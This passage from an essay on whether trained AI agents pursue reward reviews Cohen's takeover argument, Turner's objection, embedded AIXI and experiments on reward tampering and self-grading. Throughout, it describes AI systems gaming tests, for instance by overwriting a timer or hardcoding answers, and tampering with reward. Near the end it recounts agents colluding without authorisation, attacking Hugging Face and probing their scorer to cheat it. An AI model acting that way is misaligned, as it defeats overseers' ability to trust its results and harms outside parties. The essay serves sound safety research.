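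The third premise would probably fail for a chess program, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than the proximal model, in which a computer on Earth simulates a chess game and could be made to report a win. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

An interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then learn that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. This exception makes the proximal model a little more complicated but doesn't refute it. He left open whether a designer could add enough such complications to stop the agent from considering the proximal model.

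The last two premises explain why the outcome would be catastrophic rather than a nuisance. An agent that maximises long-run reward gains something from any reduction in the risk of losing it, even from one in a million to one in ten million, so it always has a use for more resources, including some of the energy people need to grow food. The other interviewer objected that the agent could more easily overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, so the agent would still have to stop them. He also didn't expect other AI systems to prevent the catastrophe. If they were also reward maximisers, the most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

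Cohen's pessimistic, short-sighted and boxed agents are attempts to make one of the premises false. He says, fairly, that the argument moves uncertainty about the future of AI into its assumptions. The conclusion is plausible if all six premises hold, but premise 5 assumes that a route to lasting control exists, and the box example doesn't show that it does.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents generally won't pursue reward for its own sake. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over completing the task when it can do only one.

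His case rests on what training does with a reward. REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that the essay covers, changes a network's weights $\theta$ after an action $a$ in situation $h$ by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If $r$ is above $b$, the action becomes more likely in similar situations. AIXI chooses actions to maximise reward, whereas in this equation reward only scales a change to the network, which may never receive the reward as an input or represent it.

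Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so. The robot may later discover that the button triggers these updates, but it has no motive to press the button itself unless training has already reinforced decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. If it has come to care about tidiness, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead. The realistic agent reasoned the same way about changing its utility function.

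One argument that trained agents will seek reward is that some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs require far more exploration than any real agent could survive, which is consistent with the incapacitation theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter. Another argument is that training selects agents for high reward, but it selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in training is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but most people don't consciously pursue it.

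He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doesn't think this matters in practice, because he knows of no real training method whose results approach AIXI as the method improves.

Turner limited the 2023 essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a separate model of the world. But a network trained this way can still learn to predict and plan internally, so a simple training algorithm doesn't guarantee a simple agent.

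### Cohen's reply and Turner's revision

Cohen answered Turner's essay in the interview with Hear This Idea. He argued that an agent that has to discover its goal as it goes along must treat some of its observations, such as a user's praise for a chatbot, as evidence about that goal. Those observations reach the agent through something physical that it can interfere with. He also thinks it would take very strong evidence to show that an agent that wasn't trying to get reward could still get far more of it than any person.

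He considers evolution a poor comparison because it is slow and responds only to what actually happens. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate situations involving sperm banks and correct the agent's behaviour before sperm banks existed.

In Cohen's terms, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" is certain of the distal model, so the dispute is largely about premise 3. Cohen thinks that such certainty requires an enormous built-in bias towards the intended task. Turner's account suggests how training could supply that bias without anyone designing it, since a network can acquire habits that produce good work without ever considering where its reward comes from. Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that must infer from feedback what counts as success, and weaker for a language model that gets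 its goal from written instructions and isn't shown its reward.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he argued that training couldn't reinforce thoughts about reward because an agent early in training wouldn't have any. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a follow-up, Turner considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may learn a stereotype of clever AIs as reward-seekers and act it out. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. To be a counterexample, a system would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time in varied tasks, without instructions or demonstrations to do so, and would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

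Whether training favours a motive also depends on which number the model tries to increase. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a model that seeks a high reward in the log files. Editing the log without changing the reward used in training does not reinforce the model's behaviour, so training has no tendency to favour that motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that fits training well, but argues that the same is true of related goals, such as gaining influence once the model is in use. A model could therefore be dangerous for much the same reasons as AIXI and still satisfy Turner's prediction.

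### Learned objectives

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a trained system to have an objective. The word can refer to a goal inside the system that guides an internal search, or to whichever goal best explains the system's behaviour. Everitt defended the second usage in his forum comments, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, a tree behaves as if it were trying to soak up sunlight, and describing it that way predicts what it will do, whether or not anything in it performs a search.

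By the same reasoning, a fully trained deep Q-network behaves as if it were maximising the game's score. Someone objected that the network does perform a rudimentary search, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value. Everitt agreed that PPO, one of the algorithms in Turner's essay, might have been a better example.

He also doubted that an internal goal would predict behaviour better in unfamiliar situations. An agent may search for the plan with the highest expected reward, but if its model of the world makes sense only in situations like those in training, its choices elsewhere may have little to do with reward. A network with no internal search can keep acting to raise the score as long as its value estimates generalise. If so, people should be even more wary, because a harmful objective could also emerge in systems that don't plan.

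This reply removes the need to find a copy of AIXI inside a neural network, but it doesn't show which behavioural objective the network has. Several may fit the same training data. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, so it pursued neither the task nor the reward. Cohen replies to such cases that an agent unable to revise its goal from new rewards isn't very advanced. That may be true, but an agent can only make such revisions if it can see new rewards, and many trained models can't see any once they are in use.

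### An agent outside its world

Another objection is that AIXI's equation treats the agent as separate from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most obvious fix, which they call joint AIXI. The agent predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its percepts.

Write $h$ for the history and $\nu_i$ for one hypothesis about the combined sequence of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

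$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h,a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h,a_t).$$

The weights $w_i$ now depend on how well each hypothesis predicted the agent's actions, including the one the agent is considering. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own choice as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory does. In ordinary AIXI, actions are inputs and don't count for or against a hypothesis.

This repair can fail in a simple world where the percept is always a copy of the action. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some endless sequences of actions, the predictor's probability for the correct percept keeps dropping below some fixed level, so the probability it gives to the whole correct sequence tends to 0. Even if it gave the correct percept a probability of 90% each time, its probability for 100 correct percepts in a row would be only about 0.003%. Ordinary AIXI includes the copying rule among its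 hypotheses, so its probability for the correct sequence never falls below the rule's prior weight.

A small change, rescaling the predictor's probabilities, partly fixes this problem. The predictor assigns some probability to no percept arriving, and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. For instance, if the predictor gives the right percept 0.6, the wrong one 0.1 and no percept 0.3, rescaling raises 0.6 to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments.

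Wyeth and Hutter's negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce the troublesome sequences, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI to illustrate these failures, not to solve them, and adds that the agent's interaction with an environment may fall outside the class of sequences it can learn.

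Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, the version built on MIRI's reflective oracles, because its own behaviour is among the things it can predict. But they call its unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

The objection weakens the box example less than it weakens AIXI's equation. The camera is part of the environment, so even ordinary AIXI can represent a covered lens, though it can't represent changes to how it chooses actions. A language model doesn't have this particular limitation, because its training data covers computers, data centres and the people who run them. The theorems still don't describe such a model, but its knowledge of its own situation makes Cohen's fifth premise easier to satisfy.

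### An agent that no computer can run

AIXI can't be computed, which is a strong objection to any forecast that depends on its complete prior. A real system can't weigh every program, and a proof may depend on hypotheses the system leaves out. Reflective AIXI is an improvement in principle, because an algorithm can approximate it better the longer the algorithm runs, but Wyeth and Hutter don't offer one fast enough to use.

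Cohen's premises require much less of the agent, which needs to form hypotheses about its reward only as well as a person does. Everitt and Hutter observe that people can easily see how tampering would increase reward, and they see no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't. In the interview, Cohen allowed that sufficiently advanced agents might take another 80 years, though he didn't think it particularly likely. The behaviour of agents in 2026 makes the first premise look considerably less remote. It is weaker evidence for the other premises, because a system may be able to test its reward channel without being inclined to.

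### What language models have done

An early experiment by Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), tested this inclination by trying to nudge Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function, which was visibly broken. According to TurnTrout, Claude modified it in 8 of 33,000 trials. As he argues, this counts against reward-seeking as a strong motive in that model. The eight cases show that a language model can tamper with its reward function, but their number doesn't explain why it did. The test also covered only tampering, and a model can seek reward without touching the mechanism that produces it.

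*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies a setting where manipulation is much easier. Its theory assumes that a manipulating action always gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per step. If manipulation is available in every state, an agent loses at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ by doing a step of honest work first, however much it discounts the future.

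They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds per run. The tasks were to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
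| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The average gap between the grade and the accuracy was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflated grades earned no reward. Llama's control over its reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the gap. Some of the remaining 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the external score measures shared wording with a reference summary, and a good summary that uses different words gets a low score. On film reviews, the gap in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

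Here the model exploited a flaw it encountered in training. The update rule reinforces high grades directly, so the model doesn't need to understand where its reward comes from, let alone value it. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, even though correct answers earned no reward in this condition. This is probably because training hadn't destroyed an ability the model already had. That explanation is more likely than Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as additive sources of reward.

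Larger models often cheat in more elaborate ways, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected test answers. Turner calls this specification gaming, which means satisfying the task as specified in an unintended way. In a comment on OpenAI's reasoning models, TurnTrout similarly says that they optimise for things like passing the tests rather than for reward. This behaviour is like that of the boat circling its lagoon, and AIXI's theory of corrupted rewards describes it whether or not the model optimises for reward.

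Some cases are hard to classify. A reader of Turner's follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, mentioned a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. By that classification, the model tampered with its reward's inputs, as Cohen's agent does with a sheet of paper, but it may have been pursuing only a good result on its current task.

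Several readers doubted that the distinction matters much. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task in a loose sense, and will try tricks that training never rewarded if these seem to count as solving it. Such a model probably wouldn't short-circuit its reward, but further training in the same direction could make it dangerous for similar reasons. Another reader replied that true reward optimisers would need different defences, with more effort spent on securing the reward function. That is a practical reason to distinguish them from models like o3, even if both cheat in the same way today.

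### Agents that studied their scorer

The closest match to Cohen's argument is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

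About 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation, and 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt writes that the motive they gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They had already found a way to get the answers within hours. But they mistakenly believed the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they experimented to find out what it checked.

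This fits the first two premises well. The agents formed hypotheses about what determined their score and made sacrifices to test them. Their mistake was also reasonable. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on LessWrong noted that the published version of the evaluation does penalise such cheating. They added that, by the report's estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs couldn't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had no honest way to pass.

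The agents were seeking a good score from a grader they had modelled, which is reward-seeking in a broad sense. This doesn't show that they met Turner's definition, because an agent aiming to pass the evaluation would behave the same way as one aiming for reward itself. Turner warns that even a model that writes about getting "higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely, repeating a pattern from pretraining, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

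Some of the behaviour falls outside the theory of a single universal agent. According to Greenblatt, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Readers of the report noted that these agents had often used most of their budget or thought they were already disqualified. An agent in that position would have had little to lose, but if it maximised only its own reward, it would still have had no reason to help. At least one other agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

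The investigators couldn't determine which motive was at work. Their investigation covered one week of activity, and they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. That month, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI had published a more direct test of reward-seeking, which gives a model contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model's behaviour on the same task changes with those beliefs, it is responding to the grader and not only to the task. Nobody could run this test on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers.
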